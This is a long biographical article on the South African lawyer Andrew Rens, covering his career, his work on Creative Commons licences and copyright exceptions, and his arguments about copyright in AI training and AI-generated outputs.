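# Andrew Rens: South African intellectual property lawyer and AI policy researcher

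## Training and career, from Johannesburg to Research ICT Africa

Andrew Rens is a South African attorney who works on intellectual property law and the regulation of digital technology. Since 2020 he has been a senior research fellow at Research ICT Africa, a non-profit think tank in Cape Town, where he writes about artificial intelligence (AI), data governance and the digital economy. Before that he spent most of two decades working on copyright, mainly on how it affects people who want to learn from books, software and other works they do not own.

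Copyright law affects AI development because it restricts copying, and the software used to train AI models has to copy huge collections of text, images and sound before it can find patterns in them. Rens took up this issue while a bill to reform South Africa's copyright law was waiting for the president's signature. In an article summarised on Infojustice's *Andrew Rens* page, he argued that the bill would let local entrepreneurs develop new ways of analysing data "without holdup from copyright holders", and that AI development in the country depended on this.

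Rens also came to AI policy through the Internet of Things, everyday objects fitted with sensors and connected to the internet. In the abstract of a paper also on Infojustice, he lists security, safety and privacy among the problems these objects cause. He argues that governments need policies to deal with these problems, but that the international intellectual property regime limits their options. On that view, anyone who wants to regulate a connected device, or the AI inside it, has to know some intellectual property law.

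### Copyright, exceptions and public licences

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work such as a book, a photograph, a song or a computer program. Authors get it automatically and can sell it, so the owner is often a publisher or a record company. Everyone else needs the owner's permission, which the owner may refuse or charge for.

Copyright statutes also contain exceptions, which let people use a protected work without permission, as when a reviewer quotes from a novel. Rens also calls exceptions "users' rights", a phrase that gives the reader's claim the same standing as the owner's.

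Legislatures write copyright exceptions in two main ways. South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 uses fair dealing, which permits a use only if it is fair and serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as private study, criticism or news reporting. American law has fair use, which can cover a use for any purpose. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and how the use affects the market for the original. The Copyright Amendment Bill, which the government introduced in 2017, would bring fair use to South Africa in a new section 12A.

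The choice between fair dealing and fair use matters most for uses the legislature did not foresee when it drew up its list, such as AI training. Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, compared the 1978 rule with the proposed one for scientists who want to analyse data held by South African public bodies, particularly public broadcasters. Under fair dealing, these scientists must fit their work into a listed purpose before they can argue that it is fair. Fair use removes that first step, but they may not know whether their work is fair until a court rules. The president referred the bill's new exceptions and its provisions on fair pay for creators to the Constitutional Court instead of signing the bill. The Centre on Knowledge Governance, a research group on intellectual property, has followed the hearing.

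A public licence has a similar effect. The author keeps the copyright but states in advance the terms on which anyone may copy the work. The best-known public licences come from Creative Commons, an American non-profit that publishes standard texts for any author to use. Research ICT Africa, for example, applied one to Rens and Haller's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (2025), a paper on liability for harm by AI systems that act with little supervision. Anyone may copy and adapt the paper, provided that they credit it and release their own version on the same terms. Public licences depend on a willing owner. Rens has spent his career on both these licences and copyright exceptions, which bind unwilling owners too but usually require an act of parliament.

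### Wits, the labour commission and the law clinic

Most of the record of Rens's career comes from biographies that his employers and publishers have posted. These biographies share whole phrases, so their agreement on a point is only weak evidence for it.

Rens studied at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He received his BA in 1990 and his LLB, a law degree, in 1992, according to his profile on the website The Conversation. He worked as a lawyer in private practice, then joined the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA), an independent state agency that settles disputes between workers and employers, during its start-up period. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Bio*, from 2005, calls this his "next real job" but doesn't give his title or duties.

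He left the commission for the Wits Law Clinic, where attorneys attached to the university represent some of the poorest people in the country. The 2005 biography describes his work there as "teaching and human rights litigation". A later version omits the "and", so it no longer suggests that he took cases himself, but both say he worked at the clinic as an attorney. During this time he also did a master's degree on intellectual property problems on the internet, which he finished in 1999.

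After the master's degree that settled his field, Rens taught at the Wits law school. His courses covered intellectual property, telecommunications, broadcasting, space and satellite law, and media law, and he started a course in information technology law. This was an unusually wide range for one lecturer, but much of it concerns who controls the channels through which information travels, a question that recurs in nearly all his later work.

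### San Francisco and the return to South Africa

Rens then became a fellow at the Center for Internet and Society, a Stanford Law School programme that studies how law and the internet affect each other. According to Research ICT Africa's *Ria welcomes Dr Andrew Rens as senior research fellow*, he worked with Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who co-founded Creative Commons. By 2005 Rens was also the legal lead of Creative Commons South Africa.

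Research ICT Africa dates the Stanford fellowship from 2002 to 2009, but Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Andrew Rens* gives 2003 to 2005 as the years he lived in San Francisco. The likeliest explanation is that he kept the title after returning to South Africa, since the Stanford page lists blog posts he wrote there, including one on a change of leadership at Creative Commons South Africa. That does not explain why the fellowship is listed as starting a year before his time in San Francisco.

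In the posts, he asked whether fair dealing covered "Helkom", a parody of the telephone company Telkom's logo. He urged South African schools to treat knowledge the way open source programmers treat code, as something to share and improve. He complained about a Canadian court order against people who had bought a particular book, and he wrote about how industrial-era intellectual property law handles traditional knowledge. He also kept his own blog, *Ex Africa Semper Aliquid Novi*, Latin for "there is always something new out of Africa".

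Back home, he helped found two non-profits. The African Commons Project dealt with copyright and works that people may freely share. Freedom to Innovate South Africa campaigned on patents and on technical standards, the shared specifications that let different companies' products work together. He was a director of both, according to openDemocracy's *Andrew Rens*. He also worked at two research units at Wits, the Centre for Applied Legal Studies and the LINK Centre, before he moved to Cape Town and joined the Shuttleworth Foundation.

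### The Shuttleworth Foundation

Mark Shuttleworth, a South African software entrepreneur, set up the Shuttleworth Foundation in 2001 to fund experiments in social change, especially in open source software and open education. It later began to back individuals as well as projects. In *I have been awarded a Shuttleworth Fellowship to change the world* (2014), a later fellow quoted the Foundation's reasoning that what keeps an idea alive after its funding ends is "not a business plan but a champion".

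Rens was the first of these fellows, from 2007 to 2010. The post covered copyright reform, open education and access to knowledge, the movement to change intellectual property rules so that more people can learn from and use information.

Mark Surman, one of the four fellows at the time, wrote an account of the programme around mid-2008, which provides a source for this period besides the official biographies. He recalled that the programme had begun about eighteen months earlier, which fits the 2007 date. Rens and two of the other fellows worked in the Cape Town office, next to the staff who ran the Foundation's grants and its own projects. The fellows had a half-joking mandate of "papers, podiums and parties", meaning that they should write, speak in public and bring people together.

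Surman counted Rens's part in a dispute over document formats among the early results. Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization to adopt OOXML, the file format of its Office programs, as a world standard, and opponents feared that this would entrench one company's product. Surman wrote that Rens had "helped South Africa drive the openness agenda" in those talks. The scheme Surman was reviewing paid him, but he called its results small and admitted that following them up had sometimes been hard and that publicising the fellows' ideas was harder still.

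According to Research ICT Africa, Rens was the Foundation's chief counsel from 2010. The work must have involved a good deal of intellectual property, since the Foundation let its fellows keep the rights in whatever they made but also wanted the results to be open. It is unclear how much of his time the post took. His profile at The Conversation and his openDemocracy biography both omit it, and Open Source Ecology's *People*, a contact list from a project the Foundation funded, lists him as a "consultant" to the Foundation. He almost certainly did not work there full-time for twelve years, because he spent several of them studying and working in the United States.

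Research ICT Africa says he held the post until the Foundation closed in 2022, but that was the year the Foundation announced it would shut down by the beginning of 2024.

### Cape Town, Duke and Washington

Rens's other posts that decade overlapped with his time at the Foundation and with each other. He was a research associate in the University of Cape Town's intellectual property research unit, and he taught telecommunications law and electronic intellectual property law at the university's law school. This was probably after 2010, since a biography on the technology news site MyBroadband, written just after his fellowship ended, does not mention it.

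He then went to Duke University in North Carolina for a Doctor of Juridical Science, a research doctorate in law, and also taught there. He received the degree in 2017 for *A Textbook Problem*, a dissertation on open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may legally copy, adapt and share. Duke suited the topic, since one of its law professors, according to Duke Law School's *James Boyle*, was a founding board member of Creative Commons and later chaired it.

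Rens turned to AI in his next job, as a postdoctoral fellow at American University's Internet Governance Lab in Washington from 2017 to 2019. The lab studies who makes the decisions that keep the internet running, including engineers, standards bodies and governments. According to Research ICT Africa, he researched the regulation of AI and the Internet of Things there. Several of the lab's news items from those years concern the Internet of Things. In October 2017 Rens gave a talk in Bengaluru, India, on surveillance, the ownership and control of connected devices, and how fragile a network becomes when such devices are everywhere.

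The lab still worked on copyright. In September 2018 it convened a panel on what it called hidden levers of intellectual property control, including the software licences that come with physical goods and the laws against getting round digital locks. A person may own a connected device outright and still need the manufacturer's permission to look at its code. As a copyright lawyer, Rens was familiar with these issues, and he was starting to write about the safety of machines.

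### Research ICT Africa

In early 2020 Rens joined Research ICT Africa, a think tank that has studied digital policy in Africa for about two decades. It collects data on how people use digital technology, advises governments and regulators, and trains officials through the University of Cape Town. Its clients have included the World Bank, several United Nations agencies and the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa. Donors pay for much of the work, and Research ICT Africa lists among them the Shuttleworth Foundation, which also employed Rens.

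He wrote on AI there from the start. When the think tank announced his appointment in March 2020, it pointed readers to a submission on AI and intellectual property that he had drafted for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. He was also researching regulation of the digital economy in southern Africa at the time. In July 2025 he published the liability paper with Haller, and in August he published *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa* as sole author.

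The latest dated records, from 2026, still place Rens at Research ICT Africa. In February he took part in a workshop near Johannesburg on AI, copyright and traditional knowledge, with African officials, AI developers and performers. Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Knowledge Governance and Just AI*, the report of the meeting, lists him under Research ICT Africa. Participants attended in a personal capacity and did not have to endorse the text, so it is not evidence of his own opinions. In June his employer's biography still described him as a researcher, an independent consultant on technology regulation and a practising attorney. Zotero's *Andrew Rens*, an undated profile on a site for managing research references, describes him as a "researcher and consultant on law and climate change", so his consulting may extend beyond technology regulation.

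## Open licences and the case for wider copyright exceptions

### Creative Commons South Africa

In *New leadership at Creative Commons South Africa*, Rens traces the project to a 2003 conference at Stanford, where Lawrence Lessig suggested that he and Rens discuss Creative Commons. Lessig later asked him to head the legal side of a South African branch and to meet Heather Ford, who was at Stanford on a Reuters fellowship. Ford became the public lead, responsible for building a community of users, and Rens became the volunteer legal lead. They were based at the LINK Centre at Wits, which does research and training in telecommunications policy and was a founding partner of Research ICT Africa.

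Rens produced a first draft of the South African licences in July 2004, as Armstrong and Ford (2005) recount in *The African Digital Commons*. Lawyers, academics and members of civil society discussed it at workshops in Johannesburg and Cape Town in March 2005, and the project launched in Johannesburg on 25 May 2005. The licences were the first in Africa, and Creative Commons (2005) counted 18 jurisdictions with their own versions by then.

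When Creative Commons (2004) announced the draft licences, most South Africans could not yet use them because only 4 million of the country's 43 million people were online. In the announcement, Rens suggested that the constitution, which had already changed the law on free expression and access to information, might also affect how copyright was enforced locally. He returned to that idea several times over the next twelve years.

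A Creative Commons licence has three layers, which Rens explained to a reporter at the launch conference. The deed summarises the licence in everyday language. The legal code is the full text, for lawyers. The machine code is a tag on a web page that lets search engines find works by what their licences permit. Kezio-Musoke (2005) quotes him in *Real people, lawyers and machines search for more ‘Common Sense’* as saying of the deed, "You don't have to be a lawyer to understand it." Rens later drafted version 2.5 to replace the original 2.0, and helped organise translations of the deed into Afrikaans, Sesotho and isiZulu.

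In 2009 he handed the project's legal work to Tobias Schonwetter, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Cape Town, whose intellectual property research unit became the project's new host. Version 3.0 was then forthcoming.

### Why the licences needed redrafting

At the launch, Bob Joliffe told Rens that the "universal" licences, Creative Commons' standard texts for worldwide use, were not legitimate because they rested on US law. Porting, which means redrafting a standard licence to fit one country's law, was meant to deal with this problem.

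Creative Commons' *Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike Draft ZA 1.0*, the South African working draft, shows how much the universal text relied on American law. Its notes explain most of the changes. They are unsigned, but Rens led the drafting. The universal text preserved users' rights under fair use and "first sale", the American rule that someone who buys a copy may resell it. The drafters replaced fair use with fair dealing and deleted first sale, a doctrine unknown in South African law. They also cut a phrase that granted rights "in consideration of" the user's acceptance. American and English courts generally enforce a promise only if each side gives something for it, but South African contract law descends from Roman-Dutch law and has no such rule.

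Other changes went beyond vocabulary. The universal text's provision on royalties for cover versions cited a section of the US Copyright Act and named American collecting agencies, so the drafters substituted section 14 of the 1978 Act and the South African agencies. They also added a clause on moral rights (an author's rights to be named and to object to mutilation of the work), because an author cannot transfer these rights under the 1978 Act. They left some problems open, such as whether "digital public performance", an American category, matches anything in South African law, which they raised in a note.

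The final version 2.0, published by Creative Commons, is governed by South African law. The adaptations it allows include versions made for people with sensory disabilities. It also has a clause on digital locks, the software that stops people from copying a file or disc. The draft barred users from distributing a work with locks that conflicted with the licence, and the final text adds a reference to the clause on fair dealing. The wording is clumsy, but the drafters apparently also wanted to rule out locks that block lawful uses. Rens and Owen Dean argued about such locks five years later.

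In 2009, Rens replied to Joliffe that the South African team had tried to avoid "undue reliance on US law", and that the wider movement had caught up by basing version 3.0 on international copyright treaties. He thus defended the South African licences but more or less conceded the point about the universal ones. His reply also weakens the case for porting, since a text built on treaties that most countries have joined needs fewer local changes. Creative Commons has since gone further in that direction, and a notice on its *Attribution 3.0 South Africa* now recommends the international version 4.0 instead.

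### Textbooks and peer learning

Rens cared about the licences mainly for what they could do for education. He explained why in *Letter from featured Superhero Andrew Rens, former Lead for CC South Africa*, written in December 2010 for a Creative Commons fundraising campaign. He argued that peer learning, in which students teach one another, is possible only with open educational resources, which in turn are possible only with open licences.

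His examples were mostly South African. Free High School Science Texts offered textbooks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology that followed the national curriculum. Siyavula let teachers write lesson materials together, and Full Marks did the same for mathematics and science quizzes. Mark Horner had started all three. Yoza published novels and short stories for young people whose only computer was a mobile phone. For peer learning, Rens cited Peer to Peer University, a volunteer project that organised study groups around open materials.

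Textbooks that many people rewrite do depend on open licences, because a teacher who adapts a chapter needs permission from everyone who wrote it, and a standard licence gives that permission in advance. But "only possible" is too strong. Armstrong and Ford found that many African organisations already gave permission in less standard ways, by stating on their websites what readers could do with their work, and saw no advantage in formally adopting a Creative Commons licence. Their guide also reports a deeper reluctance among people who had heard many stories of outsiders stealing African knowledge. They had little faith in sharing more of it, and much of what Africans put online was being read on other continents.

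For books whose owners would not use an open licence, Rens needed to change the Copyright Act.

### The open review of the Copyright Act

The Shuttleworth Foundation published a 79-page *Report on the South African Copyright Act* in 2009, while Rens was its fellow for intellectual property. He is listed first among six authors, who include Schonwetter. The names are not in alphabetical order, so he probably led the work, though the order doesn't show who wrote which part.

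The Foundation called it an open review because people who were not lawyers could take part. According to the Foundation's account, reproduced in Olivier's *Report on the South African Copyright Act* (2009), the reviewers held workshops, let anyone comment on a wiki, and combined the results into a plain-language guide to the law, a critique and a set of recommendations. The Trade Law Centre for Southern Africa and the Open Society Institute, a grant-making foundation, assisted.

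The reviewers thought that the 1978 Act defined fair dealing poorly and dealt inadequately with several matters that affect the supply of learning materials. One was orphan works, which are still in copyright but whose owners nobody can find to ask for permission to reprint. Another was parallel imports, which are genuine copies bought cheaply abroad and brought in without the local rights holder's consent. The workshops drew in people whom a government consultation might have missed, but people who attend a copyright workshop run by an open-education funder are likely to want more access. The report is therefore better evidence of what users found difficult than of what the public as a whole wanted.

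Rens soon supported the same complaints with a constitutional argument. In *Realising human rights in South African copyright legislation*, Rens (2010) found that the 1978 Act itself restricts access to knowledge, and argued that fundamental rights affect every part of South African law, including copyright. He offered New Zealand's statute as a model for allowing parallel imports.

### The exchange with Owen Dean over digital locks

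Owen Dean, a former partner in the intellectual property firm Spoor & Fisher, also thought the Act was out of date, but he wanted stronger protection for owners. In an interview with the South African news site TechCentral, he complained that the trade department had "steadfastly declined" to ratify the 1996 Performances and Phonograms Treaty, which South Africa had signed. The treaty requires members to have an anti-circumvention law, which bans getting round digital locks.

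Rens replied on TechCentral on 11 March 2010 that such rules fail at their purpose and cause harm. He argued that large-scale pirates don't need to break a lock, because they copy the whole disc, lock included. The rules do stop customers from copying a DVD they have bought, even for personal study, which copyright law permits. Region coding, the lock that prevents a DVD bought in the United States from playing on a South African machine, has nothing to do with copying.

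His main evidence came from the United States, which had adopted an anti-circumvention rule twelve years earlier in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to Rens, that law made it illegal for researchers to point out security holes that Sony's copy-protection software had opened in its customers' computers, and companies used it to try to stop people from unlocking their mobile phones. Brazil and India had not signed the treaty, and Canada had not ratified it. He added that locks do little for musicians, who earn mostly from live performances, and give record labels and film studios power over the makers of players. He thought South Africa should instead borrow from British law, which lets programmers take software apart to make other products work with it.

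Dean replied on TechCentral five days later that copyright has always included the right to prevent unauthorised copying, but digital technology has made that right very hard to enforce. He argued that digital locks enforce this existing right by technical means and anti-circumvention rules protect the locks, and that neither creates a new right or restricts users more than before. He did not want to copy the American statute, which he thought "went overboard" by going well beyond what the treaty required.

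Dean also responded to two of Rens's side arguments. He wrote that territorial restrictions were much older than region coding and that courts in several countries had upheld them against parallel importers. But those cases concerned businesses trading in imported goods, while Rens was concerned with a person who wants to watch a disc she owns. Rens had also described the 1978 Act as the work of an apartheid government keen to look European, drafted without regard to the needs of a developing country. Dean, who had been involved in the drafting, replied that the Act was about 95% the same in substance as its predecessor, itself a near-copy of a British statute. This is a good answer to the charge about apartheid, but it rather supports the charge that the Act neglected the needs of a developing country, since the British statute was not written for one.

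On 19 March Rens asked more generally how the law should respond to a new technology. South African law lets filmmakers quote from other films in line with fair practice, he wrote on TechCentral, but digital locks on DVDs prevent them from doing so. He said Parliament could ban digital locks, ban people from breaking them, or allow locks but let people break them for uses that copyright law permits.

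Suppose a documentary maker owns a locked DVD of an old film and wants to quote forty seconds of it, and the excerpt is in line with fair practice.

If Parliament bans digital locks, she can copy the excerpt from the disc. Anyone else can copy the whole film just as easily, and the studio loses a tool it could have used against them. Rens thought this option might suit someone who puts creative freedom first, but objected that banning technologies holds back innovation.

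If Parliament bans breaking locks, her quotation is still lawful, but she commits an offence by breaking the lock to get it. She can ask the studio for a clean copy, but the studio can refuse or charge her, as if she had no right to quote. She might film a television screen, with some loss of picture quality. Dean's claim that the rule adds no restriction is wrong in this case, because the lock blocks even copying that copyright law allows.

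If Parliament allows locks but also lets people break them for lawful uses, the filmmaker may open the disc, copy the forty seconds she needs and publish her documentary. Opening the disc to sell copies would still be illegal. Rens did not say outright that he preferred this option, but he objected to the other two and raised no objection to this one.

It has a practical difficulty. Few filmmakers can break a lock themselves, so somebody has to supply the software, and anyone can use the same software to copy the whole film. Dean had written that removing the locks defeats the whole object of the exercise. Neither he nor Rens gave figures. If Rens was right that serious pirates copy the lock along with the film, legalising such software would cost studios little, though it would cost them more if locks prevent a good deal of casual copying.

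The treaty may leave more room for Rens's third option than either of them allowed. Pistorius (2006) examined its companion treaty on authors' rights, which was adopted at the same 1996 conference and has very similar wording on digital locks. At the conference, South Africa's delegate, speaking for the African countries, stressed that the test was whether an act was "not permitted by law". On that reading, a country could ratify the treaty, as Dean wanted, and still let the documentary maker break the lock on her disc.

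South Africa may already have had the rule Rens warned against. In a later study he cited Pistorius's finding that section 86 of the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, which makes it a crime to disable certain technical protections, is in essence a ban on circumvention. The section has no explicit exception for education, though an accused person might argue that a lawful purpose shows a lack of criminal intent. Neither man mentioned this section in 2010.

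Dean and Rens agreed that South African copyright law needed a complete overhaul and that the country should learn from others. Dean began with authors' right, under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to the material benefits of their work, and wanted a review to first bring the law up to date with technology. Rens wanted the review to begin with conditions in the country, where too few people finished school and too many had no work. Someone could accept everything he said about the documentary maker without accepting that starting point, since her case needs only an exception that works.

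Rens's side continued to support the third option. Later proposals from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that campaigns for an open internet, list him as a contact. These proposals would prevent both anti-circumvention rules and contracts from overriding fair use.

### Textbooks as public goods

The full title of Rens's Duke dissertation is *A Textbook Problem: Providing Open Educational Resources as Public Goods*. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay, as with street lighting. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods because people can use them for free, so governments often pay for them. The contents of a digital textbook meet the first condition, since any number of students can read them at once, but copyright and digital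 locks make it possible to exclude people. The library record lists fair use among the dissertation's subjects, but it has no abstract and the text is closed to the public, so the details of his argument are not public.

Rens (2016) published a related argument a year before he received the degree, in *The right to education and the internet*, a case study for APC. It begins with a series of court cases over schools that had not received their textbooks. South Africa's constitution gives everyone an immediate right to a basic education, and in 2015 the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the state must supply every learner with every prescribed textbook before the course begins. Rens argued that the right also has a negative side, which forbids anyone from blocking access to existing educational materials. Schools have to ration paper books because only one child can use a copy at a time, but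 digital books need no rationing, so he asked what constitutional reason there could be for denying anyone access to them.

A publisher would answer that copyright exists to pay for writing the book in the first place, not to ration copies. Rens's reply is based on how South Africa buys its textbooks. The state sets the curriculum and is by far the largest customer, so it could require publishers to transfer the copyright as a condition of each contract. Instead it leaves the copyright with them, which he thought was more from inattention than by design. He wanted all taxpayer-funded educational resources to carry an open licence. He didn't estimate the cost, and publishers would presumably charge more upfront if they gave up control over later sales and editions.

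The other obvious difficulty was internet access, which only 40.9% of South African households had in 2013. Rural areas had very little. Rens wanted the same books available in print and online, and he wrote that putting a textbook online would not by itself fulfil the state's duty. In a blog post about the study, he called the lack of connections a reason to connect everyone as fast as possible.

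He also found a legal obstacle in the rules on internet service providers' liability. Providers escape liability for what they host only if they promptly remove material when someone complains, and no independent body checks the complaint. An extract that a teacher has posted lawfully can therefore be taken down. A shorter version of the study, GISWatch's *The right to educational resources and the internet*, describes the result as the end of copyright exceptions online, "not as a matter of law but of practice".

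Rens's best example of what open materials could do was Siyavula, by then a company, which had quickly supplied workbooks to students who had gone months without textbooks. He disclosed that he had advised Siyavula on copyright and had helped draft the Cape Town Open Education Declaration. That international statement had already made the demand he was repeating, for open licences on taxpayer-funded materials. The workbooks show that an open publisher can move fast in a crisis, but not whether open licensing would produce better or cheaper textbooks year after year.

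The plan's main advantage was that the government could carry it out as a buyer, without amending the Copyright Act. Rens had reason to look for a way to avoid amending it. He listed five sets of proposals for changing the Act that he had written or helped to write between 2010 and 2015, and found little evidence that any of them had influenced the government.

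## Copyright in AI training and in what AI produces

### The 2020 submission to WIPO

In February 2020 Rens made his case for wider copyright exceptions to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). He was commenting for his employer, Research ICT Africa, on WIPO's draft paper about the questions that AI raises for intellectual property. In *Comment on Draft Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy* (2020), he mostly proposed questions for WIPO to add, but his reasons included much of what he has argued since.

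He thought the draft neglected poorer countries. WIPO's members had adopted 45 recommendations on development in 2007, some of which concern exceptions and the public domain, the stock of works and inventions that anyone may use. Rens wanted WIPO to ask how patents and copyright in AI products would affect the public domain, and whether these rights would make affordable electricity harder to provide, because machine learning uses so much power. The concern about electricity is hard to reconcile with his later argument that AI companies don't need copyright in outputs as an incentive, because if they don't, granting it would hardly lead them to run more machines.

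His point about training was more practical. Only a few companies had very large collections of copyright works. If the law treated training as infringement, everyone else would need permission for each work they used. Rens expected, without giving figures, that the cost and difficulty would keep most developers in poorer countries from building such systems at all. An exception would remove only one of several obstacles, since a start-up in Nairobi would still need computing power and engineers.

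Rens argued that only a few actors, mainly in rich countries, could build and use AI systems that produce text, art, music or software. Copyright in these outputs would mostly benefit those countries, while poorer ones would spend scarce public money on enforcing it. His claim about use is now out of date, since anyone with a phone can generate a picture, but the systems are still built by few companies.

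The draft also raised the possibility of naming an AI as the inventor on a patent. Rens objected that an answer would commit WIPO to a position on whether AI can be a person, which he called a "deeply contentious political, philosophical and even religious issue". He suggested asking instead about a moratorium and about how applicants should disclose which parts of an invention came from AI.

### How training copies works

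In March 2023, Rens and Hlomani gave a slide presentation on AI to lawmakers who were considering the Copyright Amendment Bill. One slide shows an image generated by DALL-E 2, captioned "An expert explains AI copyright to parliament". The audience may have been the Western Cape's provincial parliament rather than the national one, since the speakers warned that there would be "no Silicon Cape" without a clear rule.

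They divided model building into steps and matched each step to a point of copyright law. For example, a small company in Cape Town might train software to translate between English and isiXhosa using 50,000 newspaper articles.

The company first downloads the articles, which makes a copy of each one, though an exception for temporary copies might cover this. It then converts the articles to a uniform format, which makes more copies. Next, its linguists label the text, marking names and verbs, for example. A labelled article might count as an adaptation. The company also removes unwanted material, which only deletes copies.

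The company then trains the model, using software that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well. It keeps those numbers unchanged in the finished product. Rens and Hlomani asked whether the model is a new software work with its own copyright, but left the question open. The company has copied every newspaper article at least twice during this process, though nobody has read one for free.

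Rens and Hlomani answered "Maybe" to the question of whether such training infringes copyright in the articles, and wanted the law to clearly permit most of it. They thought that outputs would infringe copyright in the training material "very very rarely", and that existing law could deal with those cases. They thought that outputs probably had no copyright of their own, but wanted the law to settle the point.

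Rens and Hlomani's answer on infringing outputs is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if only a tiny proportion of a popular generator's images infringe, that could be a large number, and each artist would have to notice the copy and sue. Copyright also doesn't protect style, so an illustrator who loses work to pictures that look like hers but don't copy them has no claim under the existing law they relied on.

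### What they asked lawmakers to change

For training, they proposed keeping section 12A, the bill's fair use clause, and adding "computational analysis" to the research it covers. The term means using software to extract patterns from works, including to train AI. They argued that South Africa would depend on other countries if it did not develop its own AI, and cited the constitution's protection of scientific research. The constitutional argument is stronger for a university scientist than for a company selling a product.

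They also argued that big technology companies don't need an exception, because their terms of service already let them use millions of people's pictures and posts. Meta did train its image generator Emu on material people had shared on its platforms, and X did the same for its model Grok, as Mareka notes in *Copyright Policy Considerations for Botswana and South Africa*. But big companies also want books, films and newspapers, and they could use a South African exception as freely as the translation company could.

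Rens and Hlomani presented American fair use as the model. They said that the narrow, detailed exceptions in the European Union and the United Kingdom "don't work", while the United States permitted most computational analysis and led the world in AI. The United States also has far more capital and computing power than South Africa, so its lead shows that a strong AI industry can exist under fair use but doesn't establish that fair use created it.

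Later events partly support their account of American law. According to the law firm CMS, a Californian court ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic had not infringed copyright by training its model Claude on books, but that it had to stand trial over its use of pirated copies. Britain has moved away from what they wanted. The South African firm Werksmans reports that in March 2026, after strong opposition from the creative industries, the British government backed away from a broad exception for training and focused instead on licensing and transparency.

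For AI outputs, Rens and Hlomani wanted the Copyright Act to state that copyright protects only the results of a human author's skill, effort and creativity. They decided against listing the AI processes that don't give rise to copyright, because the list would soon be out of date.

Their main reason was that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and AI needs no encouragement. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023. These investments are good evidence that companies will build models without owning what the models produce. They are weaker evidence that a small studio would spend months making an animated film with AI tools if rivals were free to copy it.

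Whether their rule would protect that studio depends on how much of the film counts as human work. Writing and revising two hundred prompts takes effort, and Mareka cites the American scholar Matthew Sag, who expects that such prompting may one day earn copyright. If a court agreed, the human-author rule would exclude much less than Rens and Hlomani intended.

Their answer that outputs "probably" have no copyright is doubtful in any case under the 1978 Act. The Act's definition of an author covers computer-generated works, and gives authorship to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating them. A user could argue that she is that person. The work would still have to be original, but the provision strengthens the case for an amendment.

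Rens developed both proposals in policy briefs that year. Rens, Hlomani and Msipa (2023), in *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa*, argued that models from the global North already leave Africa out of their training data and results, so the continent needs its own models. They wanted African copyright laws to clearly authorise AI training. Rens, Msipa and Hlomani (2023), in *Generative AI and sustainable creativity*, warned that AI outputs threaten the livelihoods of creative people and the growth of creative industries, and argued against copyright in those outputs.

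The positions in the two briefs have conflicting effects on artists. Letting developers train AI on copyrighted works for free makes it cheaper to build systems that compete with artists. Refusing copyright in the outputs helps artists only when a client needs exclusive rights. A drinks company that wants to stop rivals from using its jingle has a reason to hire a musician, but a shop that wants background music doesn't, and music that anyone may copy is even cheaper.

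### More weight on artists

Rens paid much more attention to the harm to artists in his 2025 paper on intellectual property for just AI. In the published summary, he argues that generative AI uses copyright works to make cheap substitutes for human work, which reduces demand for the originals and makes culture less diverse. He criticises AI companies for invoking fair use or fair dealing "to exempt themselves from compensating thousands of creatives". He adds that some companies now treat their training data as a trade secret, which makes regulation harder.

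Two years earlier, Rens had recommended American fair use to lawmakers. The striking change of tone since then is probably a change of emphasis rather than position. The summary includes no proposal to withdraw the exception for training or to make developers pay, and it lists the absence of exceptions for training among the reasons litigation is difficult. His view of outputs has not changed.

He can also support fair use and still reject a particular company's claim to it. In 2023 he and Hlomani asked only for "most" computational analysis to be lawful. The translation software in Cape Town doesn't replace the newspapers it was trained on, but a service trained on recordings of amapiano, a South African style of dance music, that then sells cheap amapiano tracks may well replace some of the originals. Still, complaining that companies avoid compensating artists implies that the companies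 owe them something, and the summary leaves open when they do.

### The DABUS patent

In the same summary, Rens mistakenly writes that South Africa granted an AI called DABUS the status of "co-inventor". The patent named no human inventor. Mhangwane and Cochrane (2022) report in *South Africa was wrong to patent an AI's 'invention'* that in 2021 the country's patent office became the first in the world to grant a patent listing an AI "rather than a human being" as the inventor.

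The patent doesn't establish that South African law accepts AI inventors, however, because South Africa registers patents without substantive examination. Officials check the paperwork, but not whether the invention is new or whether the named inventor can legally be one. A court may consider those points if someone challenges the patent. The grant does support Rens's 2020 suggestion of a moratorium, which would have given officials a reason to stop the application.

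### Payment for artists and ownership of outputs

Mareka, a lawyer in Gaborone, makes the opposing case on training. Creative work in southern Africa is insecure, often short-term and badly paid, and generative AI threatens to make these conditions worse while companies profit from artists' work. Mareka would let researchers use protected works freely for non-commercial purposes, but wants artists to be paid when companies train commercial systems on those works.

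Collecting societies, which license the works of many members together and share out the fees, would claim the money. They would use watermarks and metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file, to find their members' works in training data. This would answer part of Rens's argument about cost, since a developer could deal with one society instead of thousands of artists. The developer would still have to pay, though, and a start-up might not be able to afford the fee.

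Mareka admits that societies in Botswana and South Africa would first need much better technology for monitoring online use. They would also need to see the training data, which companies are starting to hide, as Rens complained. A law requiring disclosure would therefore help both Mareka's plan and Rens's.

Their disagreement hardly affects public research. Okorie argues that data scientists at public research institutions neither need nor should need a licence to use material held by public bodies, and Mareka's exception for non-commercial research is consistent with that view. Rens would also let local businesses train models without permission.

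Sarumi, Tsebee and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view from Rens on AI outputs. In *Enhancing creativity and innovation through the protection of AI-generated works*, they want African countries to protect these works to support the continent's creative and digital economies. A studio in Lagos or Johannesburg that relies on AI tools would find it easier to sell its films if nobody else could copy them.

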